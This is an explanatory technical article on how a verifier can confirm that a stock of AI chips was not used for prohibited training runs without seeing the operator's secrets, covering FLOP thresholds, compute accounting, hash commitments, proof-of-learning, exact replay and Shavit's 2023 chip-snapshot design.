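# Privacy-preserving verification that computing power was not used for prohibited AI training

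## What a verifier must learn and what an operator may keep secret

Privacy-preserving verification of AI training lets the owner of a large stock of computer chips show an outsider that nobody used them to train a forbidden AI system, without handing over the code, data and conversations the chips process. Its methods come from cryptography, chip security and arms control. The *operator* runs the chips and must show that it obeyed the rule. The *verifier* checks the operator's claim and does not trust the operator. A verifier could be a national regulator checking a company, or one government checking another.

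### What the rules count

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. Inference uses the finished model to answer questions and leaves the weights unchanged. Both run on the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so a hall full of GPUs looks much the same from the outside whether it is doing training or inference.

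Rules about training mostly count arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For each piece of text in the training data, the chips first run the model forwards to get a prediction, then work backwards through it to find how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the cost of the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass. The forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so forward and backward together take about six:

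C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, with the example of a model that has 3.8 billion weights and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The same guidelines offer a second route that never looks inside the model:

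C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips actually reached. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 hours on the H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware formula is more useful to a verifier because it requires no facts about the model, and since U cannot exceed 1, a count of chips and hours gives an upper limit on any training that could have taken place.

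Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its provider (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must also count computation outside the main training run. If it generated 100 samples of private synthetic data and kept the best 10 for training, the computation used to generate all 100 goes into the total.

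The United States had a higher threshold for just under fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the order's revocation to 20 January 2025 and describes its June 2026 successor, Order 14409, as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

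Both thresholds rest on self-reporting. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it knows that the model will. The provider estimates the figure itself, and the guidelines require only that the estimate be accurate to within 30% in the provider's "best judgement". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, but it can use those powers only on models it knows about. Some people who build these systems want something firmer. Signatories of the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

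A reporting requirement can work despite some dishonesty, but an outright ban between rivals probably cannot. The most detailed proposal for such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low enough that they would have prohibited both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the proposal's estimates. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues concede that the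 political will for it does not exist.

How much a verifier must learn depends on the wording of the rule. To enforce a ceiling on training compute, the verifier only needs to establish that no run exceeded it. But the same draft treaty also restricts monitored runs to techniques on an approved list, and nobody can check that without learning something about the developer's algorithms, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Most of the methods in the following sections are for verifying the ceiling.

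### Why a negative claim is harder than a positive one

Suppose an operator declares training run A and proves beyond doubt that it used 8 × 10²³ FLOP and broke no rule. The operator could also have carried out an undeclared run B on nearby machines, and the proof would not reveal it. The claim that no prohibited training took place concerns every chip and every hour, so a verifier can accept it only with *coverage*, an account of chip use complete enough to rule out run B.

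*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms that the entries are true, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The paper notes that this last step is not trivial for most ways of classifying a chip's work.

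The stricter the limit on training compute, the more completely an operator must account for its chips' activity. An operator with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At half of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6% of the total, so the operator must account for more than 97% of everything its chips did before the verifier can rule out such a run. A cautious verifier would assume full speed, and then the operator may leave only 1.3% unexplained. At the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, a hidden run at half speed would take 26% of the chip-hours and would be much harder to overlook. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could not be completed on this cluster in 90 days.

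Chips outside the declared data centres cause the same problem. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to cheat would spread a training run over many sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips in each, and conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari describe the commercial version, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. The draft treaty therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP.

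Scher and colleagues point out that coverage depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. If new factories doubled the monitored stock, a hidden data center with older chips could still train whatever it could train before. Coverage therefore includes registers of chips, like the one in the 2023 compute-monitoring design, and techniques for locating them. Rahman and Tajdari object that neither is sufficient while the regulator does not know what the chips are doing.

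The amount of computation a verifier must detect also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. They would restrict research on algorithms for this reason. A verifier that monitors only hardware can respond only by lowering the threshold, which requires still fuller coverage of that hardware.

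### Whose secrets are at stake

Letting inspectors in and showing them everything is a crude method that would work now. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But the inspectors would leave knowing more than they needed to verify compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares them with software, which both sides can read down to the byte to confirm that it keeps nothing beyond the agreed result, whereas nobody can check a human memory this way.

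The developer has the most obvious secrets. Its weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. Its code and training data show how to build the next model. If the developer is a state or works for one, the code and data may also show a rival where that state's systems are weak.

The cloud customer is often a separate party, because many developers and ordinary businesses rent chips from an operator. How many chips a customer uses, when, and for what kind of job can reveal a product launch or a change of strategy. A government might require disclosure of customer information through law alone. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to keep records of foreign customers' names, means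 of payment and internet addresses.

Verification can also expose users, whose conversations make up most inference. The obvious way for a verifier to confirm that a chip was answering questions is to read the questions. Developers and operators can at least negotiate the terms of a check, but users have no part in that negotiation, and a method that perfectly protects the weights may still expose users' conversations.

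Verifiers may also have secrets to keep. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which itself contains such knowledge, and notes that an operator who sees a test in advance can prepare for it. In most of the designs below, though, the secrets belong to the operator.

*Leakage* is whatever the verifier, or anyone else, learns beyond the answer to the agreed question. Some leakage is built into the method. A meter that reports a building's power draw also shows how busy the site is, even when used as agreed, and the parties can discuss that before they sign. Other leakage occurs when someone steals the equipment, breaks into it, or sets it to do more than the agreement allows. An operator therefore has to judge a method by its worst case as well as its intended use. For example, a sensor on a power cable might record one coarse reading a second under the agreement,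 but far finer ones after a secret software change. Rahman and Tajdari cite work from 2022 in which Maia and colleagues recovered the layout of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the non-profit FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers in May, mentions open sensor designs as a partial remedy, since the operator could then inspect what the device is able to send out.

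### Fixing a record without showing it

Several of the methods use the same cryptographic technique, which lets an operator commit to the contents of a record now and reveal parts of it later, or never. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same code, but a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code or to work out the input from its code.

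To make a *commitment*, the operator hashes a file and gives the verifier the code. If the verifier later sees the file, it can hash the file and compare the codes, so the operator cannot swap in a different version. A verifier who suspects that the file is a particular public dataset could also hash that dataset and see whether the codes match. To prevent this, the operator mixes a secret random number into the file before hashing and discloses the number only when it opens the commitment.

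A training record may hold millions of items, and the operator will want to open a few of them without touching the rest. A *Merkle tree* makes this possible. Suppose the record has four saved copies of the weights, W1 to W4. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs:

- h1, h2, h3 and h4 are the hashes of W1, W2, W3 and W4
- h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together
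- the root is the hash of h12 and h34 together

The verifier receives only the root. Later it asks for W3. The operator sends W3 (with its random number) and two codes, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from W3, then h34 from h3 and h4, then the root from h12 and h34, and checks that it matches the root it received earlier. A match confirms that W3 was in the record from the start, and the verifier learns nothing usable about the other three copies. The saving grows with the size of the record. For a record of about a million items, the operator sends 20 codes along with the item.

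A commitment stops an operator from changing a record later, but it doesn't show that the record is true. The operator can commit to a false account that leaves run B out of the tree.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier can test a committed record by picking steps at random and checking each of them thoroughly. If a fraction f of the steps is false, one random pick misses the falsehood with probability 1 − f. For k independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false step is therefore

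1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps are false, the chance that 300 random checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the cheat. This holds whether the record has 30,000 steps or 30 million, as long as 1% of them are false. In general, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of steps that are false, so the verifier needs about 3,000 checks if 0.1% are false.

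Checking a sample of steps is unlikely to catch a very small falsification. If one step in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Whether that matters depends on how much an operator can gain by falsifying one step, which varies by method. Detection is also less likely when the checks are imperfect. If each check exposes a false step only half the time, a 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. The verifier must also choose the steps after the operator has committed, and in a way the operator cannot predict. Otherwise, the operator will make sure that those steps are clean.

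The formula implies that good coverage takes fairly few checks. In the example of the 10,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP filled 2.6% of the chip-hours. About 115 random checks of chip-hours would have a 95% chance of hitting it, provided that they are drawn from every chip and every hour and that each check can determine what the chip was really doing. Both conditions are hard to meet. Each check also exposes some of the operator's work to a person or a machine, so fewer checks reduce both leakage and expense.

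Spot checks are meant for what cryptographers call a *covert adversary*, an opponent who cheats only if detection is unlikely. Even a 95% chance of detection does not deter an opponent who is indifferent to being caught. Let G be the gain from a successful violation, L the loss on being caught (with the gain forfeited), and p the chance of detection. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p)G exceeds pL. At p = 0.95, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss.

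For a cloud company that faces fines and the loss of its customers, 19 to 1 is probably enough of a deterrent. It is less clear that it would deter a government that believes the first superintelligence will permanently settle the balance of power, and Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as their main opponent. Detection also doesn't help against a party that breaks the agreement openly. In that case, Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions and, ultimately, on other states disrupting the project.

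### Maturity and trust

The methods differ widely in *maturity*, which can be described on a rough scale. A method may exist only as an argument on paper, or it may have been simulated, demonstrated on one chip or a small model, demonstrated on a cluster of many chips working together, or put into use. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. By the May 2026 workshop, the components had improved, but many of the approaches were still not ready to deploy at scale.

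Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and protected even from the machine's owner, is a commercial feature of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run a demonstration in which mutually inspected code processed private data from several organisations. He thinks such tools are good enough to start with for commercial models. But the demonstration used only data that the participants chose to bring, so it doesn't show whether the tools would work on undeclared runs.

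Every method also requires the parties to trust somebody. With confidential computing, they must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its secret keys. Repeating an operator's computations requires a facility that neither side can use to steal the other's secrets, such as the sealed, jointly overseen one in the Oxford and RAND verification schemes. A sensor is only as reliable as the assurance that nobody has altered it or its surroundings. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, replace much of this trust with mathematics, but they cover only the computations that somebody submits. Who the parties trust can matter more than the number of safeguards. For example, a Chinese inspectorate that relied on the security features of American data centres would mostly be trusting Nvidia, an American company.

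## Proof-of-learning: checking a training record by repeating parts of it

An operator can commit to a false training record, so the verifier has to test the record, most obviously by repeating part of the computation. Training suits this because it proceeds in small steps, and each step depends only on the current weights, the next batch of data and a few settings. Anyone who has those can repeat a step without repeating the earlier ones.

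*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea with a protocol meant to prove that somebody did the training. It was designed to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to catch hired machines that return made-up results, not to verify treaties, but it is also useful for compute accounting. An operator that hides an undeclared run B has to explain what its chips were doing in the meantime, and the easiest way is to exaggerate the declared run A. If nobody can forge a record of run A with less computation than run A itself takes, the computation in the record really took place.

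### What the operator logs and what the verifier repeats

During training, the operator keeps four lists:

- a copy of the weights, or checkpoint, every k steps
- the index numbers of the data items used in each step
- a hash of those items
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate, which governs how far one step moves the weights

The operator encrypts the lists so that only the verifier can read them, then signs the result. It must also show where its starting weights came from, because otherwise a thief could take a finished model, train it a little further and claim that the stolen weights happened to be its random starting point. The verifier runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the operator declared, unless the weights come with their own proof-of-learning.

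The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. Within each epoch (one pass through the training data) it ranks the intervals by that distance and repeats the Q largest. For an interval that starts at step t, it loads the recorded weights Wₜ, trains for k steps on the logged data with the logged settings, and arrives at weights of its own, W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the interval if

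d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance, for example the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

One of the models in the paper is ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, 128 at a time, for 200 epochs of 390 steps. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every 39 steps, and the weights change most in the sixth epoch between steps 2,067 and 2,106. The verifier loads the checkpoint from step 2,067, asks for the 4,992 pictures used in the next 39 steps and checks them against the logged hashes. It then repeats those 39 steps and compares its weights with the operator's checkpoint from step 2,106. Jia and colleagues express this distance as a share of the distance between two models that different parties trained from scratch, so a distance of 1 is typical of unrelated models. If the threshold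 δ is 0.1, the interval passes at a distance of 0.02, but the verifier rejects the record at a distance of 0.6.

The verifier checks the largest steps because honest steps are usually small, while a forged record tends to contain a jump. Jia and colleagues tried a forgery that joined a short genuine run to a slightly retrained copy of somebody else's model. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so checking the largest step in each epoch would expose the forgery. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of hitting the jump.

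But this rule is predictable, so an operator that knows Q can take Q genuine but oversized steps in every epoch, and the verifier will use all its checks on those. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or watching for the loss of performance that oversized steps would probably cause.

### Why two GPUs disagree

The tolerance cannot be zero, because rounding means that an honest repetition rarely gives exactly the same numbers. A computer stores each number with a fixed count of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small addition is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

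A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that types of GPU with different numbers of compute units split the sum differently, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of addition. They fixed the software version and the random seed and switched on the available settings for deterministic arithmetic. Three types of Nvidia GPU then each repeated their own results exactly but still produced three different trained models.

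A difference in the last digit hardly matters within one step, but the next step starts from it. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 on the scale where 1 means unrelated. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the error was 0.955. The verifier therefore has to check a run interval by interval, because repeating it from the beginning and comparing the final weights doesn't work. Deterministic settings in PyTorch, a common training library, reduced the error for the whole run to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings made no difference for the larger ResNet-50.

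Because of the tolerance, a dishonest operator can pass with any weights within δ of the true ones. Saving checkpoints less often takes less storage, but more rounding error builds up in each interval, so δ has to be larger. The tolerance also means the verifier can't just compare hashes, because two sets of weights that differ in one final digit have unrelated hashes. The verifier needs the weights themselves, which is why Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees. Later researchers got false records accepted using less computation than honest training requires, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud recount in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

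### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues, who had regulators and mistrustful governments in mind, want a verifier to be able to check both that the work was done and that the declared data, and no other data, produced the weights. They call a protocol that can establish this a proof-of-training-data. The operator hands over a *training transcript* containing the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

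The verifier still repeats some segments, but it compares the error with the distance the weights travelled in that segment:

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result. If the recorded weights moved by about 10 units and Ŵᵢ is 0.5 units from Wᵢ, e is about 0.05. The segment passes if e is below an agreed limit.

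Repeating segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a test cheap enough to run on all of them. It relies on the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. The error in its predictions is called the loss. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In an honest run, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then slowly fades. The verifier takes 1% of the texts from each segment, computes M at the neighbouring checkpoints and checks whether M peaks where it should according to the transcript. Invented checkpoints don't have this peak. Together, the new tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier repeats.

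The same effect gives an upper estimate of how much declared data the operator skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose over a segment for each held-out text and finds the value below which the lowest tenth fall. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below that value, but very few of the texts the model trained on will. If 5% of the declared texts fall below it, the operator skipped at most half. This may be the most useful of the tests for compute accounting, because an operator with something to hide would want to claim more training than it did. In simulations, the test distinguished honest segments from ones with even small omissions.

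The last defence uses a random seed to fix the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator computes the seed by hashing every data item, then hashing the resulting hashes together with a number of its choice. Changing one bit of one item therefore reshuffles the whole dataset. The operator cannot design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches those data.

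To test this, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps, and then falsified the transcript. When they spliced two runs together, the weights jumped at the join and the model's memory of earlier data broke off there. When they hid the jump by inserting fabricated checkpoints between the two runs, the peaks in M disappeared. They also found the memory effect in published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models.

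Undeclared extra data are harder to find. The verifier can't test whether a model has memorized texts that the verifier doesn't know about, so the memory test missed the extra data and only repeating the segment exposed them. Repeating it worked even when the extra data were computer code amounting to 5% of the segment. But the run had 18 segments, and a verifier that repeats three at random has a one-in-six chance of picking the altered one. A large addition also makes the weights move further than usual, which helps the verifier choose which segments to repeat. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that an operator might hide a larger one by secretly lowering the learning rate.

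Their method also leaves out reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data from these attempts do not exist when training starts, so the operator cannot derive a seed from them.

### Settling disputes by exact replay

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance. Their scheme is "optimistic", which in cryptography means a claim stands unless somebody challenges it. A customer who distrusts a training company can ask an auditor to repeat the entire run. The company and the auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare the roots. If the roots match, the company trained as agreed.

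If they don't, the two parties compare hashes down the tree to find where their records first differ. In the tree of four checkpoints from the section above, W1 to W4, suppose both sides have the same h12. The first two checkpoints then match, so the discrepancy is in the second half. If they also have the same h3 but different values for h4, the dispute is over the steps between W3 and W4, and a judge with little computing power can repeat just those. With a million checkpoints, the search takes about 20 rounds. It also makes the auditor accountable, because an auditor who falsely accuses the company has to name the interval where it supposedly cheated.

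All this requires honest repetitions to agree to the last bit. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the company and the auditor compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Most disagreements between GPUs are in the final digits, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies close to the point where it changes direction. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So the company logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

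With this log, every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights, both when training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. A dishonest company could still choose how to round borderline values, but the resulting model would be one that correct training on the agreed data could have produced. Borderline cases were rare, and the auditor had to correct about 20 to 25 values per step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged.

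Since the company cannot tell in advance which values the auditor will need, it has to log the rest too. For GPT-2, the compressed log was about 20 megabytes for a step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would fill roughly 15 petabytes, even for this very small model. The computing power the auditor needs is a bigger obstacle, because the auditor repeats the whole run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that audited every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined. A treaty verifier would probably do better to repeat a few randomly chosen intervals and require an exact match.

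### Larger runs

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report a training run that allows this kind of check. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. By the 6 × P × D formula, the run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 600 times as much as the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, but below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty.

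Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip and generates random numbers in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware. It also fixes the order of the data, however many GPUs take part, and the order in which the GPUs combine their results. An auditor can therefore replay any of the 80,957 steps on a single machine, even one with a consumer graphics card, and compare the outcome with a published hash.

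A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need roughly 20 minutes to replay one. Checking 300 random steps, enough to catch a record with 1% false steps 95% of the time, would take that GPU about four days. This estimate assumes the auditor has the weights from just before each step. Gensyn released full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so most checks would take longer because the auditor would first have to replay the steps since the last checkpoint. The run was also five to seven times slower than one with ordinary software, a slowdown that the 2026 blueprint discussed below is designed to avoid on frontier clusters.

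All of this is the company's own account. Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes whenever a restart made them repeat some steps, but they don't report how many steps, if any, outsiders have repeated.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the overhead of exact replay by leaving the operator's software unchanged and giving the extra work to the verifier. The researchers ran tests to find out how Nvidia's matrix units round and in what order they add, then reproduced the units' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This worked for three GPU generations and for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a training step, but a verifier would still have to reproduce the other operations and the sums across chips.

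*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works with a 4-bit number format, which newer chips use to save time and memory. Training in this format is unusually sensitive to how the work is divided. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens as the same change did in a common 16-bit format. But the products of such short numbers usually fit into the chip's 32-bit running total without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't matter. CertiSum checks when this is so and recomputes the remaining sums exactly. With this method, AMD and Nvidia chips gave identical results over 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model. In tests on AMD chips with larger inputs, steps took 12 to 60% longer than without the guarantee of identical results. Two hundred steps is a very short run, but if the agreement holds in longer runs,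 a verifier could check an operator's work without buying the same make of chip.

### What the checker gets to see

To repeat a step, the verifier needs the weights, the data and the code, which are the operator's main secrets. The encryption in Jia and colleagues' protocol keeps out third parties, but the verifier holds the key. They also give a formula for the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see:

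1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

with S steps per epoch and E epochs. In the ResNet-20 example, repeating just one step per epoch exposes 40% of the pictures over 200 epochs, and repeating one 39-step interval per epoch exposes practically all of them. A language model that goes through its data only once would give away a much smaller share. Its weights are another matter, because a single checkpoint from near the end of training is almost the finished product.

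Exact arithmetic does not solve the privacy problem. OPEN-1B avoids it only because Gensyn publishes everything. Srivastava and colleagues say that their scheme works for closed models only if the company is willing to show the auditors its weights. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that everyone trusts with secrets and leave confidentiality to later work, but they suggest using a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator would give the verifier only hashes of the weights and data, and would bring the originals to the cluster for checking. Repeating parts of a training record protects privacy only under an arrangement like this, which the sealed facilities described later are meant to provide.

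## Weight snapshots on every chip: the 2023 compute-monitoring design

Repeating parts of a declared training run from its record can confirm what that run did, but it cannot reveal a run that the operator never declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore starts from the chips instead of the record. Every data-centre chip would keep a log of the weights that passed through its memory, and the operator would have to produce a training transcript that explains each entry. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that the verifier knows which ones exist and can inspect a random sample. The paper sets out a design without a prototype and lists the problems that remain to be solved before it could work.

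### What the chip records

A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) freezes the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his main example. It copies the shard into the operator's own storage, hashes the copy, and saves the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew the schedule would swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

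One shard is enough to identify a run, because it contains millions or billions of numbers and a different run would almost certainly not produce the same ones. An operator might still try to invent a training history that ends in the same shard. Shavit thinks this would be very hard but doesn't prove it.

Freezing a chip can slow down a training run, because the other chips may have to wait for it. If 10,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, there are 1,000 interruptions a day. If each one held up the whole cluster for a second, the cluster would lose about 1% of its computing time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose nearly 12%. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, so chips should take snapshots as rarely as the sampling allows.

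### One inspection, from the draw to the verdict

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and the rule forbids training runs above about 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator regularly sends the verifier the hashes its chips have logged, each with a hashed transcript of the run that produced it. Each month the verifier draws 64 serial numbers at random from a directory of all the operator's chips.

For each number drawn, an inspector visits the data centre, or the operator removes the server's storage drives and sends the server to a neutral site. The inspector first checks the serial number to confirm that this is the right chip and that the operator hasn't resold it. Next, the inspector reads the log and compares its hashes with the ones the operator reported. Finally, the inspector looks for tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks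 damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

The verifier must then check whether the transcripts are genuine, using a jointly trusted, disconnected cluster with no permanent storage, like the one Choi and colleagues suggested. The cluster checks the operator's originals against the hashes, then repeats a segment of the training, as in proof-of-learning. Because of rounding, the repeated weights will rarely match the logged hash. The operator therefore also supplies the saved copy of the shard, which must match the hash, and the cluster checks that its own result is close enough to that copy.

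If the transcript proves valid, the cluster calculates the quantity the rule covers, such as total computation, and reports only whether the operator passed. A snapshot from a run that had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass, while one from a run that had used 1.5 × 10²⁵ would fail. A missing chip or a hash without a transcript would also count against the operator.

The operator must keep transcripts of small runs too, because a shard alone does not show how much training produced it. The operator might also declare one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring operators to generate the starting weights from a random seed, as Choi and colleagues do, so that partly trained weights can't pass as new. A rule that allows further training of existing models would need an exception for runs that start from trained weights,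 and the operator would have to attach the earlier transcript.

Forgery remains the least settled part of the design. The operator knows the true transcript, which helps it write a false one, and a state might spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit calls for a method that makes forgery prohibitively expensive, and the memory tests he developed with Choi and colleagues were an early attempt. He also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret. Because the operator has to commit to its transcript before it knows how the verifier will examine it, even imperfect tests might deter forgery.

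### How many chips the verifier must inspect

The sampling follows the spot-check formula from the first section. An inspection only helps if the chip took part in the forbidden run and also logged a snapshot of it. The chance of both is

q = (n / C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

where n is the number of chips in the hidden run, C the number the operator owns, f the number of snapshots per chip per day, and M the number of days between rounds of inspection. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, the second factor is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier needs

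k = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

inspections, spread over the time the run lasts. Shavit works this out for several models, on the assumption that the operator trains for a year with every H100 at full speed and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching it. For an operator with 100,000 chips, his figures are:

| Run to be caught | FLOP | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
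| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

A run one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many inspections to detect. At the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year, or 7.6% of the operator's chips. At 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins, the verifier would have to inspect every chip seven or eight times a year, and sampling would no longer save work.

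These figures also slightly overstate how well the design works, because a snapshot from early in a forbidden run does not prove a violation. At that point the model has had less training than the rule allows, and the operator could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, and only snapshots from the second half count. A verifier that wants to catch every run above the limit has to halve H, the run size used in the calculation, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

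Taking snapshots more often than every ten days would hardly help, since 95% of the chips in the run already have one after a month. If snapshots were taken every 100 days, only 26% would have one by then, and the verifier would need nearly four times as many inspections.

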